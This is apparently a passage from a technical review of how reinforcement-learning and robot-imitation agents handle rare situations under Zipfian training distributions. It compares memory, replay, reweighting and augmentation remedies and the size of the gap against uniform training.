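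They used this signal to alter suspect images more strongly rather than to fill a memory. On three skewed datasets, accuracy on the rarest classes was about two points higher than with SimCLR. Altering every image strongly worked less well, so the signal seems to carry useful information.

That information may reflect difficulty more than rarity. The method also raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points on balanced subsets of CIFAR-100, where no class is rare. Rare classes also aren't always hard. On Places-LT, a skewed set of scene photographs, SimCLR's features did best on the rarest classes, with 35.6 percent accuracy against 31.1 percent on the most common. Zhou and colleagues also mention that some researchers working with mislabelled data take a high loss as a sign of a wrong label and discard the example.

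An agent sees nearly the same view many times, whereas the photographs in a dataset mostly differ. A contrastive loss penalizes similarity between each image and all the others it is compared with, including near-copies. If those include n copies of a view and the encoder gives them all the same vector, the loss for that view can't fall much below ln(n + 1), which is 2.3 for nine copies and 4.6 for 99. A view without copies can have a loss near zero. A familiar place could therefore have a higher loss than a rare one and be mistaken for the rarer of the two. The most common Gridworld map supplies 65 percent of episodes, so near-copies must be frequent, though different target pictures would make them less alike. In the 3DWorld, a blank wall probably looks much the same on every map, so its loss may stay high however often the agent sees it.

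The running average also has less time to build up than it did with photographs, because an agent's buffer constantly replaces its states, whereas Zhou and colleagues followed a fixed set of images throughout training. Fernandes and colleagues do not list the batch size. If each update uses 32 stretches of experience, a state stays in the Gridworld buffer for 16 updates, and its first loss still makes up 63 percent of its average at the end. With eight stretches, it stays for 64 updates, and its first loss makes up 15 percent. With 32 stretches, the average is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the network is learning the state.

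Fernandes and colleagues do not report how many of the copied states came from rare pairs, although this would be easy to count because the map and goal behind every state are known in these environments. Their evidence is that choosing states by the running average gave better scores than choosing at random, and that choosing by the latest loss alone gave worse results, though they give no figures for the second comparison.

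Research on exploration gives a reason to do the direct check. *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Wang, 2023) examined bonuses meant to reward an agent for reaching states unlike any it has met in all its training. These bonuses did not accurately reflect how novel the states were, and used alone they hardly improved exploration. They are a different signal from the contrastive loss, but they show that a measure designed to track novelty can fail to do so.

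Fernandes and colleagues address the related "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty may get stuck in front of a screen of random static because the static is always new. They argue that their memory keeps only rare trajectories that matter to the task, because it stores LSTM states shaped by the reinforcement learning loss.

This reply seems only partly right. The task loss influences what a stored LSTM state contains, and the agent can learn to ignore memories that don't help. But the program ranks states by their contrastive loss alone, so a confusing and useless image can still enter the memory. Dull views that resemble many others seem more likely to fill the memory than static does, because an image and its altered copy contain the same static and the encoder could learn to match them. None of the test environments includes a deliberate source of noise or distraction,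 so the experiments don't settle the question.

### Comparisons with other memories and games

Fernandes and colleagues also tested HCAM, the memory that stores whole sequences in chunks. On rare cases, it scored 0 percent in the Gridworld and in both Labyrinth orders, and 3.1 percent in the 3DWorld. On uniform evaluation, it scored 25.6 percent in the Gridworld, 31.6 in the 3DWorld, 20.3 in the forward Labyrinth, and 25.6 in the reversed Labyrinth. HCAM did slightly better than plain IMPALA in the reversed Labyrinth, both on the training distribution (56.2 against 53.8) and on uniform evaluation (25.6 against 21.3), although Fernandes and colleagues describe it as worse.

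These results are weak evidence against HCAM. It succeeded in only 75.9 percent of Gridworld training episodes, so it had not learned even the common cases properly. Lampinen and colleagues found that HCAM agents needed a reconstruction loss to succeed, and Fernandes and colleagues do not mention using one. HCAM also normally empties its memory between episodes, so it would have no record of earlier rare episodes.

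Another comparison agent used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. It scored 5.7 percent under uniform evaluation in the Gridworld, where an agent that always walked into some object would score 10 percent. It had evidently learned very little, so outperforming it is only weak evidence that another agent works well.

The researchers also ran the full method on 56 Atari games and report that it outperformed two versions of IMPALA on 32 of them. Two of the 32, Enduro and Venture, are ties in which every agent scored zero. On ten games known for difficult exploration, they count seven successes, including the tie on Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent averaged 86 points, less than the reward for the first key. The researchers didn't control how often situations occurred in these games, so we can't tell from the scores whether the memory helped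 with rare ones.

### How far others have confirmed the results

The reported gains differ between versions of the work. In a 2022 workshop abstract, Fernandes and colleagues reported improvements over IMPALA of 20.3 percent under uniform evaluation and 50.2 percent on the rarest fifth of an unnamed Zipfian task. In the 2025 Gridworld results, both improvements are 25.2 points. If the task is the same, the rare-case gain has shrunk from about two learned pairs to one. The rare and uniform scores in the 2024 thesis match those in the 2025 paper, but the thesis's main table swaps the full method's two Labyrinth training scores.

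All three versions come from one team, which could not reproduce Chan and colleagues' original baseline on 20 maps and 20 objects. No other group appears to have published a replication or a successor tested on the same environments. A full-size repeat would provide far more evidence about rare cases, because the original Gridworld has 16 rare pairs and the original Labyrinth has six rare tasks.

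## Do replay and rebalancing do better than memory and auxiliary losses?

Fernandes and colleagues' method picks out experiences that seem rare so that the agent can recall them while acting. A more direct approach is to train on rare experiences more often, without changing the agent's memory or features. The best-known such technique, prioritised replay, raised the rare score of Chan and colleagues' R2D2 agent from 0.36 to 0.44 on the putting task. Reconstruction losses gave IMPALA a similar gain on the same task. But prioritised replay improved R2D2 at least as much on objects in general, so there is little sign that it helps rare cases in particular.

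### How prioritised replay works

An agent with a replay buffer stores its recent experience as transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It trains on batches drawn from this store. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing surprising transitions more often. They measure surprise by the temporal-difference error:

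δ = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the reward to come after action a in state s. The first two terms are a better-informed estimate, because they include the reward that followed. If the agent expected 0.2 from lifting a whisk and the episode ended with a reward of 1, the error is 0.8.

Each transition's priority pᵢ is the size of its latest error plus a small constant. The probability of drawing it is

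P(i) = pᵢ^ω / Σₖ pₖ^ω

The exponent ω sets how strongly surprise affects sampling, and at ω = 0 every transition is equally likely to be sampled. (The original paper calls it α, but this report uses ω to avoid confusion with the exponent that sets an environment's skew.) A second version uses pᵢ = 1/rank, where the transition with the largest error has rank 1. The sampling distribution is then Zipfian with exponent ω, but with transitions ranked by error instead of frequency.

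Drawing some transitions more often changes what the network learns, so the method multiplies each update by a weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of stored transitions, and the program divides all the weights by the largest so that none exceeds 1. β sets the strength of the correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. For the version based on error size, Schaul and colleagues chose ω = 0.6 and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training.

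Suppose a buffer holds one surprising transition, with an error of 1, and 9,999 familiar ones, with errors of 0.01. With ω = 0.6:

| | Surprising transition | Each familiar transition |
|---|---|---|
| p^ω | 1 | 0.063 |
| Probability per draw | 0.00158 | 0.0001 |
| Weight at β = 0.4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 0.063 | 1 |
| Influence at β = 0.4, relative to uniform replay | 5.2 | 1 |
| Influence at β = 1, relative to uniform replay | 1 | 1 |

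The surprising transition turns up in about one in every 20 batches of 32, compared with one in 313 under uniform replay. But at β = 1 the correction cancels this advantage, because the network takes many small steps on the transition instead of a few large ones, and on average they add up to the same change. A rare case gains extra influence only when β is below 1. Chan and colleagues list β = 0.6, which would give the transition in this example three times the influence it has under uniform replay.

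The method is still in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same two formulas to train language and vision-language models.

### What it does for infrequent experience

The clearest evidence that prioritisation can help rare classes comes from a small image experiment. Schaul and colleagues removed 99 percent of the training images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 but kept the test set balanced. A classifier that drew images according to their latest error made fewer mistakes than one that drew them uniformly, and came close to the performance of one that counted every error on a rare digit 100 times. The experiment used β = 0, so it did not correct for the extra influence of images drawn more often. The researchers also chose each network's step size by its performance on balanced data, which Chan and colleagues ruled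 out in their own work.

Schaul and colleagues tested replay on rare successes in the Blind Cliffwalk, where the agent must choose the right one of two actions at every state and any mistake ends the episode. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions. With 16 states, only one of the 131,070 stored transitions earned a reward. Replaying the transitions with the largest errors greatly reduced the number of updates the agent needed to learn.

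On 57 Atari games, prioritised replay raised a strong agent's median score from 111 to 128 percent of human level and about doubled its learning speed. These scores do not separate rare situations from common ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, no version scored above 1 percent of human level. Replay, like an external memory, can help an agent repeat a success only after the agent has had one.

### The result on the putting task

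Chan and colleagues removed prioritised replay from their R2D2 agent and trained it again on the putting task.

| R2D2 agent | Uniform evaluation | Rare evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Without prioritised replay | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| With prioritised replay | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gain | 0.10 (20%) | 0.08 (22%) |

Prioritised replay improved the scores on all fifty objects and on the ten rarest by nearly the same proportion. If the agents with and without it handled the ten frequent objects equally well, the gain of 0.10 over all fifty objects means a gain of 0.125 over the other forty, compared with 0.08 for the ten rarest. Chan and colleagues also tried a larger priority exponent to cope with the strong skew, but it made little difference. The evidence is weak because the rare-object score with prioritised replay has a deviation of 0.08 across runs, as large as the gain.

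The putting task is also an indirect test of replay. The agent never has to put a rare object anywhere during training, so the buffer holds no successful example to replay. Replay can only improve what the agent learns about these objects from lifting them. The lifting task and the Gridworld would be more direct tests, but Chan and colleagues report no results without prioritised replay for either.

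### Why surprise is a poor stand-in for rarity

A rare situation has a high priority only if the agent predicts its outcome badly. This should often be the case in the lifting task. An agent that guesses among three objects and predicts a reward of 0.33 has an error of 0.67 when it succeeds and 0.33 when it fails, while its errors on familiar objects are close to zero. In the Gridworld, however, an agent that never reaches a rare goal soon learns to predict no reward there. Its error and the goal's priority then fall to zero, even though the agent still fails every time.

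Some transitions also stay surprising however often the agent sees them. If an action pays 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the error is 0.5 every time. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest prioritising transitions by how much their error has changed since the last replay. This worked no better in their early experiments, though they point out that their environments contained little randomness.

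To be replayed, a transition must also still be in the buffer. Chan and colleagues' buffer has a size of 100,000. If each entry is a sequence from one episode, five or six entries would come from a rare goal on a rare map in the Gridworld.

### Importance sampling for known rare events

Some rare events happen whatever the agent does, such as a broken link in a computer network or a gust of wind that tips over a robot. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume that the agent learns in a simulator where the researchers can change how often such events occur. They write the probability of the next state as

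p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′ | s, a) + ε g(s′ | s)

where ε is the natural probability of a rare event, f describes ordinary operation and g describes what happens in a rare event. The simulator uses a larger probability ε̂ instead of ε. To compensate, the learner multiplies its estimate of what follows by ε/ε̂ after a rare event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after an ordinary step.

Suppose a network earns 1 on an ordinary step and loses 1,000 when a link fails, which happens once in 1,000 steps. The true average is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001 per step. A learner that samples steps at their natural frequency has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure in 500 steps, and would then conclude that the network earns 1 per step. If the simulator makes the link fail half the time, the weights that correct for this are 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for ordinary steps. The weighted outcomes are −2 and 1.998,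 which still average −0.001, but their variance is about 250 times smaller than under natural sampling.

Frank and colleagues' algorithm adjusts ε̂ during learning, according to how much rare events contribute to the value of each state. In this example, the contributions of failures and ordinary steps are almost equal in size, so the best rate is close to one half. The algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy without improving it. *FIRE* (2022) applies the same weights to Q-learning, which learns what actions to take, and uses it to move computing tasks around a network with rare failures.

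This method needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, the true value of ε, and a way to recognise rare events. More importantly, it solves a different problem from Chan and colleagues' benchmarks. Frank and colleagues explicitly consider only rare events that have a large effect on the average outcome. Rare pairs of map and goal in the Gridworld give the same reward as any other, so they hardly affect the average. Importance sampling would make the estimate of that average less noisy without giving these cases more weight.

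### Reweighting by task

To make rare cases count for more, the training objective itself has to change. If there are K situations and situation k has frequency pₖ, the learner can multiply its updates in that situation by 1/(K·pₖ). The expected gradient becomes

Σₖ pₖ · (1/(K·pₖ)) · ∇Jₖ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇Jₖ

which is the gradient for uniform training. In the Gridworld, this would give the rarest pair of map and goal a weight of about 1,000 and the most common a weight of 0.006. An agent would meet the rarest pair once in 400,000 episodes and then make an enormous update based on that single attempt.

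A developer could avoid such extreme weights in the Labyrinth by choosing the thirty tasks equally often. Chan and colleagues say this would not be a satisfying solution to their benchmark, because in real use it may be hard to work out how experience is skewed. A household robot, for example, has no list of situations and their frequencies. Experience may also be skewed within a category that looks well covered. A robot could lift mugs every day and still almost never meet one lying on its side behind a toaster.

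One recommendation is to reweight experience by something the agent can observe, such as its temporal-difference error or clusters in its representations. But temporal-difference error is an imperfect measure of rarity, and clusters help only if the encoder already separates rare cases from common ones.

### Two proposals without rare-case results

Chan and colleagues also suggest two approaches they did not test. The first, an exploration bonus, could help where the agent's actions affect what it encounters, for example if a robot can choose which room to enter. It could not help in the lifting task, where the environment selects both the objects and the instruction.

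The second is distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. Suppose an action usually earns 1 but loses 50 in one case out of 100. Its average return is still positive, at 0.49, but the full distribution also includes the large loss. It is less clear how this would help in the lifting task, where an episode earns either 0 or 1. Apart from the timing of the reward, the average there already determines the whole distribution.

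### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Two robot studies from 2026 do report results for rare tasks. Both use imitation learning, without rewards, on the benchmark of ten simulated tasks described earlier, which has 46 demonstrations of the most common task and five of the rarest.

Zhu and colleagues first tried resampling, drawing demonstrations of task j in proportion to nⱼ^q, where nⱼ is the number of demonstrations and a smaller q favours rare tasks. At q = 0.25, the most common task is drawn only 1.7 times as often as the rarest, instead of 9.2 times. Average success was 27.1 percent at this setting, compared with 26.5 percent without resampling, but it was only 25.1 percent at both q = 0.5 and q = 0.75. They conclude that repeating the same few demonstrations adds no useful variety. However, the averages cover all ten tasks, so performance could have improved on rare tasks and worsened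 on common ones.

Approaching-Phase Augmentation creates new training examples. Skewed data had raised the risk of failing to reach a rare task's object more than the risk of failing afterwards, so the method concentrates on the arm's approach to the object. It takes the approach segment of a common-task demonstration and replaces the target object with one from a rare task. In simulation, it swaps the object and renders the scene again. For a real robot, it locates the object in the camera image and paints the new one over it. The new examples have instructions such as "approach the wine bottle". The method also rewords the original instructions to match, so that one might begin "approach the wine bottle then" and continue with the rest of the task.

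This raised average success from 26.5 to 36.1 percent in simulation, and from 39.1 to 54.1 percent on six tasks with a real robot arm. The new examples and the new wording worked only together. In simulation, the examples alone gave 26.9 percent and the wording alone 26.0. Average success was 28.8 percent with three examples added per task, 36.1 with six and 32.0 with nine, so the 36.1 percent result comes from the best of the three amounts tried.

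*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* changes the training loss instead of the data. The method finds the tenth of the image that matters most both to the instruction and to the robot's action, judging by the network's attention, and hides it. The network then predicts an action from the full image, z⁺, and from the masked image, z⁻, and the method combines them:

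z = z⁺ − 0.3 z⁻

The subtraction removes part of what the robot would do without seeing the relevant object, such as reaching for the bowl it usually picks up. The extra loss trains what remains to match the human's action. Its weight depends on how many demonstrations N a task has:

weight = (N_max − N) / (N_max − N_min)

The weight is 0 for the most common task, 0.76 for a task with 15 demonstrations, and 1 for the rarest. A separate loss, applied to every task, trains the network to predict the action from the masked image.

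The next table groups the paper's results for MiniVLA, which both studies used. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Tasks | No remedy | Approaching-Phase Augmentation | Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most common | 60.1 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| Other seven | 32.5 | 34.6 | 43.8 |
| Three rarest | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.5 |

The paper reports that success on the three rarest tasks rose from 11.3 to 23.5 percent, but this compares the new method with Approaching-Phase Augmentation. The gain over no remedy is 7.3 points, mostly from putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, where success rose from 38.1 to 54.3 percent. On the rarest task, putting the bottle on a rack, success rose only from 0 to 2.4 percent.

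The three most common tasks gained more, 14.4 points. Even the most common task rose from 68.4 to 80.0 percent, although its own examples had a weight of 0 in the frequency-dependent loss. The method therefore seems to have improved the policy in general, and giving more weight to rare tasks cannot be the whole explanation. (The paper also reports gains for a larger model, π0.5, but labels those simulation results "synthetic" without explaining the word.)

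Another test of the method kept the instruction the same but made some surrounding scenes rare, which is closer to the hidden skew that worries Chan and colleagues. Average success rose from 34.7 to 37.6 percent in simulation and from 28.5 to 34.3 percent on a real robot.

Both methods make training slower. According to the logs, training took 5.9 hours without a remedy, 7.2 with Approaching-Phase Augmentation and 10.3 with Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning. These timings are not a controlled comparison, and they don't include producing the altered images. Neither method slows the robot down after training. Both methods require the developer to know how many demonstrations each task has, which is easy with a labelled collection but harder for an agent that gathers its own experience.

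### Which results are comparable?

The putting task offers the fairest comparison between replay and the other remedies, since Chan and colleagues evaluated them the same way there. Prioritised replay added 0.08 to the rare score and reconstruction added 0.09, a difference far too small to matter with three runs per agent. The two remedies also improved different agents, since replay was added to R2D2, a Q-learning agent, and reconstruction to IMPALA. Even with prioritised replay, R2D2 scored 0.44 on rare objects, below the 0.49 of plain IMPALA, which has no replay.

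Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. On the same robot benchmark with the same model, Zhu and colleagues report 26.5 percent average success without a remedy, while the later paper reports 40.8 percent. That 14-point difference is larger than the average gain from either method. Approaching-Phase Augmentation added 9.6 points in the original study but only 4.0 in the later one. These gains are even less comparable to the 25 points that external memory added in Fernandes and colleagues' small Gridworld, where a single learned route accounts for the whole increase.

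The remedies could also work together, since they change different parts of the agent. Schaul and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the priorities used for replay might also help decide which memories to keep or erase. None of these studies tests replay, external memory and a self-supervised loss both separately and together, using the same algorithm in a full-size Zipfian environment.

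## How far do agents remain behind those trained on uniform experience?

The importance of a gain of a few points on rare cases depends on how much better the same agent would do if trained with every situation equally likely. Chan and colleagues write that, even with their remedies, performance in rare situations stays "substantially lower than that achieved when training experience is uniform", but none of the tables in their preprint includes a uniformly trained agent. Indirect estimates suggest that the difference is large in the Gridworld, while in the lifting task it could be anything from slight to large.

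### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Write S(D, T) for the score of an agent that trained on distribution D and then took test T.

| Gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headline gap | S(skewed, training mix) − S(skewed, rare) | Lifting: 0.999 − 0.59 = 0.41 |
| Within-agent gap | S(skewed, common) − S(skewed, rare) | Putting: 0.987 − 0.49 = 0.50 |
| Training gap | S(uniform, rare) − S(skewed, rare) | Lifting: unknown − 0.59 |

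Only the training gap compares an agent with one that had uniform experience. The headline gap shows how much an average conceals. The within-agent gap is closer to what people usually mean by poor rare-case performance, but it is the sum of three quantities:

[S(skewed, common) − S(uniform, common)] + [S(uniform, common) − S(uniform, rare)] + training gap

The first bracket is what the agent gained from extra practice on common cases. The second is the difference in difficulty between common and rare cases for an agent that practised both equally.

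Suppose an agent trained on skewed experience scores 0.95 on common cases and 0.40 on rare ones, while a uniformly trained agent scores 0.85 and 0.60. The skewed agent's within-agent gap is 0.55, of which 0.10 comes from extra practice on common cases and 0.25 from the greater difficulty of rare ones. The remaining 0.20 is the training gap, the amount by which the skewed agent trails the uniformly trained one on rare cases. In the putting task, the within-agent gap also includes the drop in score from having to combine skills.

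### The missing control

The word "uniform", which appears often in Chan and colleagues' results, describes the test rather than the training. For example, their captions label the learning curves "Rare - uniform", "All - uniform" and "All - Zipfian (training distribution)". In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they say that agents fail to learn adequately about rarer situations, but they do not mention uniform training.

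Chan and colleagues may have based their claim on earlier experience. They began their search for settings with values that had worked well in uniformly distributed versions of similar environments, so they knew that agents could do well under such conditions. But supporting the claim requires a score for a uniformly trained agent on the same rare cases in the same environments. That score would probably be easy to get, since the published benchmark already includes uniform versions of its environments as tests, and researchers could train an agent on those.

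Fernandes and colleagues also describe none of their comparison agents as trained on uniform experience. The agents differ in memory and losses. Robot imitation offers a more direct comparison, because Zhu and colleagues replaced balanced data with skewed data and found a large drop in performance on less common tasks, though the skewed set was also much smaller.

### Limits on the size of the gap

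The published scores still put upper and lower bounds on the training gap. The gap cannot exceed 1 − S(skewed, rare), because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

Two assumptions give a lower limit on the training gap. The first is that uniform training, which maximises the uniform score directly, runs long enough to produce a uniform score at least as high as skewed training does. The second is that the rare cases are no harder than the rest, so a uniformly trained agent should do about as well on them as on everything else. The gap is then at least S(skewed, all) − S(skewed, rare), which is 0.69 − 0.24 = 0.45 for plain IMPALA in the Gridworld.

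| Environment and agent | Training gap at least | Training gap at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting, plain IMPALA | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Lifting, with image and language reconstruction | 0 | 0.34 |
| Gridworld, plain IMPALA | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gridworld, with image reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Smaller Gridworld, Fernandes and colleagues' full method | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 3DWorld, Fernandes and colleagues' full method | 0.24 | 0.44 |

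By this reasoning, Chan and colleagues' claim is probably right for the Gridworld. Reconstruction raised the rare score there by 0.05, which is at most a ninth of the plain agent's gap. The lower limit on the gap is higher with reconstruction than without it, because the uniform score rose more than the rare score.

The limits for lifting are too far apart to be very useful. Even the lower limit of 0.06 may be too high, because elimination helps the agent only under uniform evaluation.

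Either assumption could fail. The Gridworld's frequency ranks aren't obviously related to difficulty, but its rare cases come from only four maps, which might happen to be hard. Uniform training might also be slower at first. An agent that spends most of its time on one map can quickly learn to move and collect a reward there, while one that faces twenty maps equally often has to learn more before it can do anything reliably.

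### An indirect comparison in the Labyrinth

For the Labyrinth, the reference is the IMPALA agent of Espeholt and colleagues, whose scores served earlier as a guide to task difficulty. It presumably had about equal experience of all thirty tasks, as is standard in multi-task benchmarks. The next table compares its average scores with those of Chan and colleagues' plain IMPALA agent, on a scale where 1 is human level.

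| Training order and tasks | Reference agent | Skewed agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, six rarest | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Forward, other 24 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Reversed, six rarest | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Reversed, other 24 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In the forward order, the agent trained on skewed experience falls much further behind on the rare tasks than on the others, as expected if rarity is the cause. In the reversed order, it falls slightly less far behind on the rare tasks than on the others. The reference agent also does better on the other 24 tasks in both orders, so part of its lead may come from better settings or longer training.

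Skew could also explain some of that general lead. At α = 1, only the seven most common tasks get more than the one-thirtieth of episodes each would get under uniform training. The other 23 get less, and 17 of these are among the "other 24" in the table. A skewed agent might therefore do worse on most tasks, including many outside the rarest six.

The comparison has several other weaknesses. Chan and colleagues list no batch size among their IMPALA settings, so it is unclear how the two agents' total experience compares. Two of the six tasks that are rare in the reversed order appear in the reference scores as separate test versions. The reference averages also count any score above human level as 1, while Chan and colleagues don't mention a cap. Without a cap, the reference score for those six tasks rises from 0.49 to 0.58, and the shortfall from 0.14 to 0.23. The forward result is therefore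 moderate evidence of a training gap, and the reversed result is too uncertain to be more than weak evidence for or against one.

### What could the gap consist of?

Three explanations for a training gap are that the agent gets too few rare episodes, that common cases overwrite what it learns from them, and that it explores too poorly to succeed in them. A budget of one million Gridworld episodes shows how skew could cause all three problems. The expected number of visits to the 16 rarest pairs of map and goal is

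skewed: 1,000,000 × 0.0074² ≈ 55

uniform: 1,000,000 × 16/400 = 40,000.

| | Skewed training | Uniform training |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to all 16 rare pairs | 55 | 40,000 |
| Visits to a typical rare pair | 3.4 | 2,500 |
| Episodes between visits to that pair | 290,000 | 400 |
| Successes on rare pairs at a 1-in-20 success rate | 3 | 2,000 |
| Visits to the most common pair | 392,500 | 2,500 |

Under skewed training, the agent would need about 730 million episodes to visit the rare pairs 40,000 times. This shortage of visits is a problem only because the agent learns so little from each one. On average, more than 15 of the 16 rare pairs come up at least once in a million skewed episodes, so an agent that mastered a pair after a single visit would score about 96 percent on rare evaluation.

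The agents trained for at least 3.8 million episodes, based on three million updates of at least 128 steps each. That gave them at least 210 rare visits, or about 13 per pair. Plain IMPALA still scored only 0.24.

Interference could explain why so few of these visits had a lasting effect. Under skewed training, about 290,000 other episodes pass before the same rare pair returns, and each update in between can change the weights used for that pair. Schaul and colleagues' two-context problem shows how such updates can undo earlier learning. But those episodes can also help, since a route on one map teaches the agent to recognise walls and avoid the wrong objects. Espeholt and colleagues report positive transfer in their multi-task training, where practice on some tasks improved performance on others, so the million common episodes might help more than they interfere.

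Exploration matters because even an agent choosing objects at random would earn only about three rewards from its 55 rare visits. An agent that has learned to head for the common goals may do worse than random on the rare ones.

The agent and the classifier scored almost the same in Chan and colleagues' finding task, which suggests that poor exploration was not the main cause of failure there. But that task offered only two objects, so the result is weak evidence about the Gridworld, where the agent has to find one object among twenty.

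### A control that would separate the causes

Comparing skewed training with uniform training would measure the whole gap but not explain it. A third agent, trained uniformly but with only as many rare episodes as the skewed agent, could help explain it. The simplest way to arrange this is to stop uniform training after 1,375 episodes, which include 55 rare ones on average.

Both agents would then have the same amount of rare experience, but the skewed agent would also have nearly a million extra episodes of other kinds. Comparing the two agents on the rare pairs would show whether those extra episodes hurt or helped. If they helped, the remaining gap between the skewed agent and one trained on a full million uniform episodes would come from too few rare visits.

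An agent can hardly learn to see and move in 1,375 episodes, so a fair test would first train both agents on a separate set of maps.

Another version keeps the total at a million and changes only how the episodes are shared out.

| Training | Each rare pair, on average | Each of the other 384 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 3.4 | from 4 to 392,500 |
| Matched | 3.4 | 2,604 |
| Uniform | 2,500 | 2,500 |

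The training gap is then the sum of two differences:

[S(uniform, rare) − S(matched, rare)] + [S(matched, rare) − S(skewed, rare)]

The first difference measures the effect of fewer visits to rare pairs, including the longer wait between visits, and the second measures the effect of concentrating the remaining episodes on a few common pairs. That concentration could hurt performance by causing more interference or by giving the agent too little variety to learn a general way of searching. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by testing the agent on a rare pair just after a visit and again 100,000 episodes later, since a fall in its score would point to interference.

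To test the role of exploration separately, researchers could show the agent trained on skewed experience the correct route in each of its rare episodes, without changing the number of those episodes. If its score on rare cases rose sharply, the agent's trouble would be finding the goal, and better exploration might help more than extra visits. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues report any of these controls.

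### How error falls as skewed experience accumulates

Theory gives some idea of how the gap should change with more training. Consider an idealised learner that masters a situation after meeting it once. After n episodes, it has probably met every situation with an expected number of visits, n·p(x), of at least one. Since p(x) = 1/(Z·x^α), these are the situations up to about rank

x* = (n/Z)^(1/α).

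If α is greater than 1, the combined probability of all the rarer situations is roughly proportional to x*^(1−α), so the learner's error on its own training distribution falls roughly as

n^−(1 − 1/α).

Cutting this error to a tenth takes 100 times as much experience at α = 2 and about 32 times as much at α = 3.

With fifty objects and α = 3, the learner would know about nine objects after 1,000 single draws, and only 0.4 percent of further draws would produce one of the other 41. If all fifty were equally likely, each would come up about 20 times in 1,000 draws, and the learner would know them all. The learner trained on skewed draws has an excellent training score but a very large training gap.

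Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *How rare events shape the learning curves of hierarchical data*, find the same exponent for deep networks, which do not memorise a case after one example. They write it as a/(1 + a), where a = α − 1. Their networks classify artificial data generated by a grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand a symbol into smaller parts. The probabilities of the rules follow Zipf's law. They also find that the error is multiplied by a large constant, which depends on the data's hierarchical structure. The networks could therefore need far more examples than the idealised learner, even though their error falls at the same rate.

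These formulas describe average error on skewed data, so they predict the training score better than the rare score. The error on a single situation of rank x changes little until n approaches 1/p(x), which is about 150,000 draws for the rarest of the fifty objects. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) fits power laws to simulated Zipfian data but shows a similar effect in real text, where especially rare words appear as steps in the learning curve. The power law also stops holding when the number of situations is fixed, as in all three benchmarks, because the idealised learner's error falls much faster once the rarest situations have appeared several times.

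Skew can also speed up early learning. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) trains one-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences, with 128 symbols and 32 rules for each. Learning the most frequent rules takes on the order of 128 examples when the rules follow a Zipfian distribution, but 4,096 when they are equally likely. The lower limits on the training gap assume that uniform training always does at least as well on a limited budget, and this result is a reason to doubt that assumption.

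All of this work concerns supervised or predictive learning, where every example includes its answer. An agent that rarely succeeds on rare cases would probably learn them even more slowly. The power law also doesn't apply to the Labyrinth because α = 1 there, which makes the exponent zero.

### Combining parts seen only once

An agent might need fewer rare episodes if it could assemble a rare case from parts it already knows. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that this can work in a linear model, even when some of the parts appeared only once in training. Each example contains a few features, and its label is the sum of their values:

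f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 or −1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose an example contains two common features worth 2 and 3 and a rare feature, and its label is 9. Once the learner has learned the common values from other examples, it can infer that the rare feature is worth 4. If it likewise infers from another example that a second rare feature is worth 1, it can predict 5 for the two together, a combination absent from its training data. The proof relies on most examples containing at most one rare feature. If two unknown features always appeared together, the learner could learn only their sum.

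The result assumes that features occur independently and that the learner fits its training data as closely as possible. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², each learned rare value includes the noise in the one label it was learned from. The expected squared error on a combination of t such features is then at most about σ²t. For power-law frequencies, the explicit error rates require α to be above 1 without noise and above 2 with it.

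Zhou, Ma and Ge also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was accurate on new combinations, but one that processed all three images as a single input did significantly worse. In another experiment, some training examples included handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and each kind of character appeared only once. Networks that processed images separately could handle two of these characters together only if they had memorised the training data. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation and made the results much worse.

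The Gridworld offers many chances to combine knowledge in this way. In a million skewed episodes, about 7,400 use the four rarest maps, but only 55 of those also have a rare goal. An agent that learned a map's layout while looking for common goals, and could combine it with the picture of a new target, would have 135 times as much useful experience. The low scores on rare cases suggest that the agents mostly fail to do this. This may be because the picture of the target is part of the same image as the agent's surroundings, so the encoder processes them together, much like the less successful digit network. The comparison is loose, because a route is not a sum of values and a reward doesn't show where the agent should have gone.

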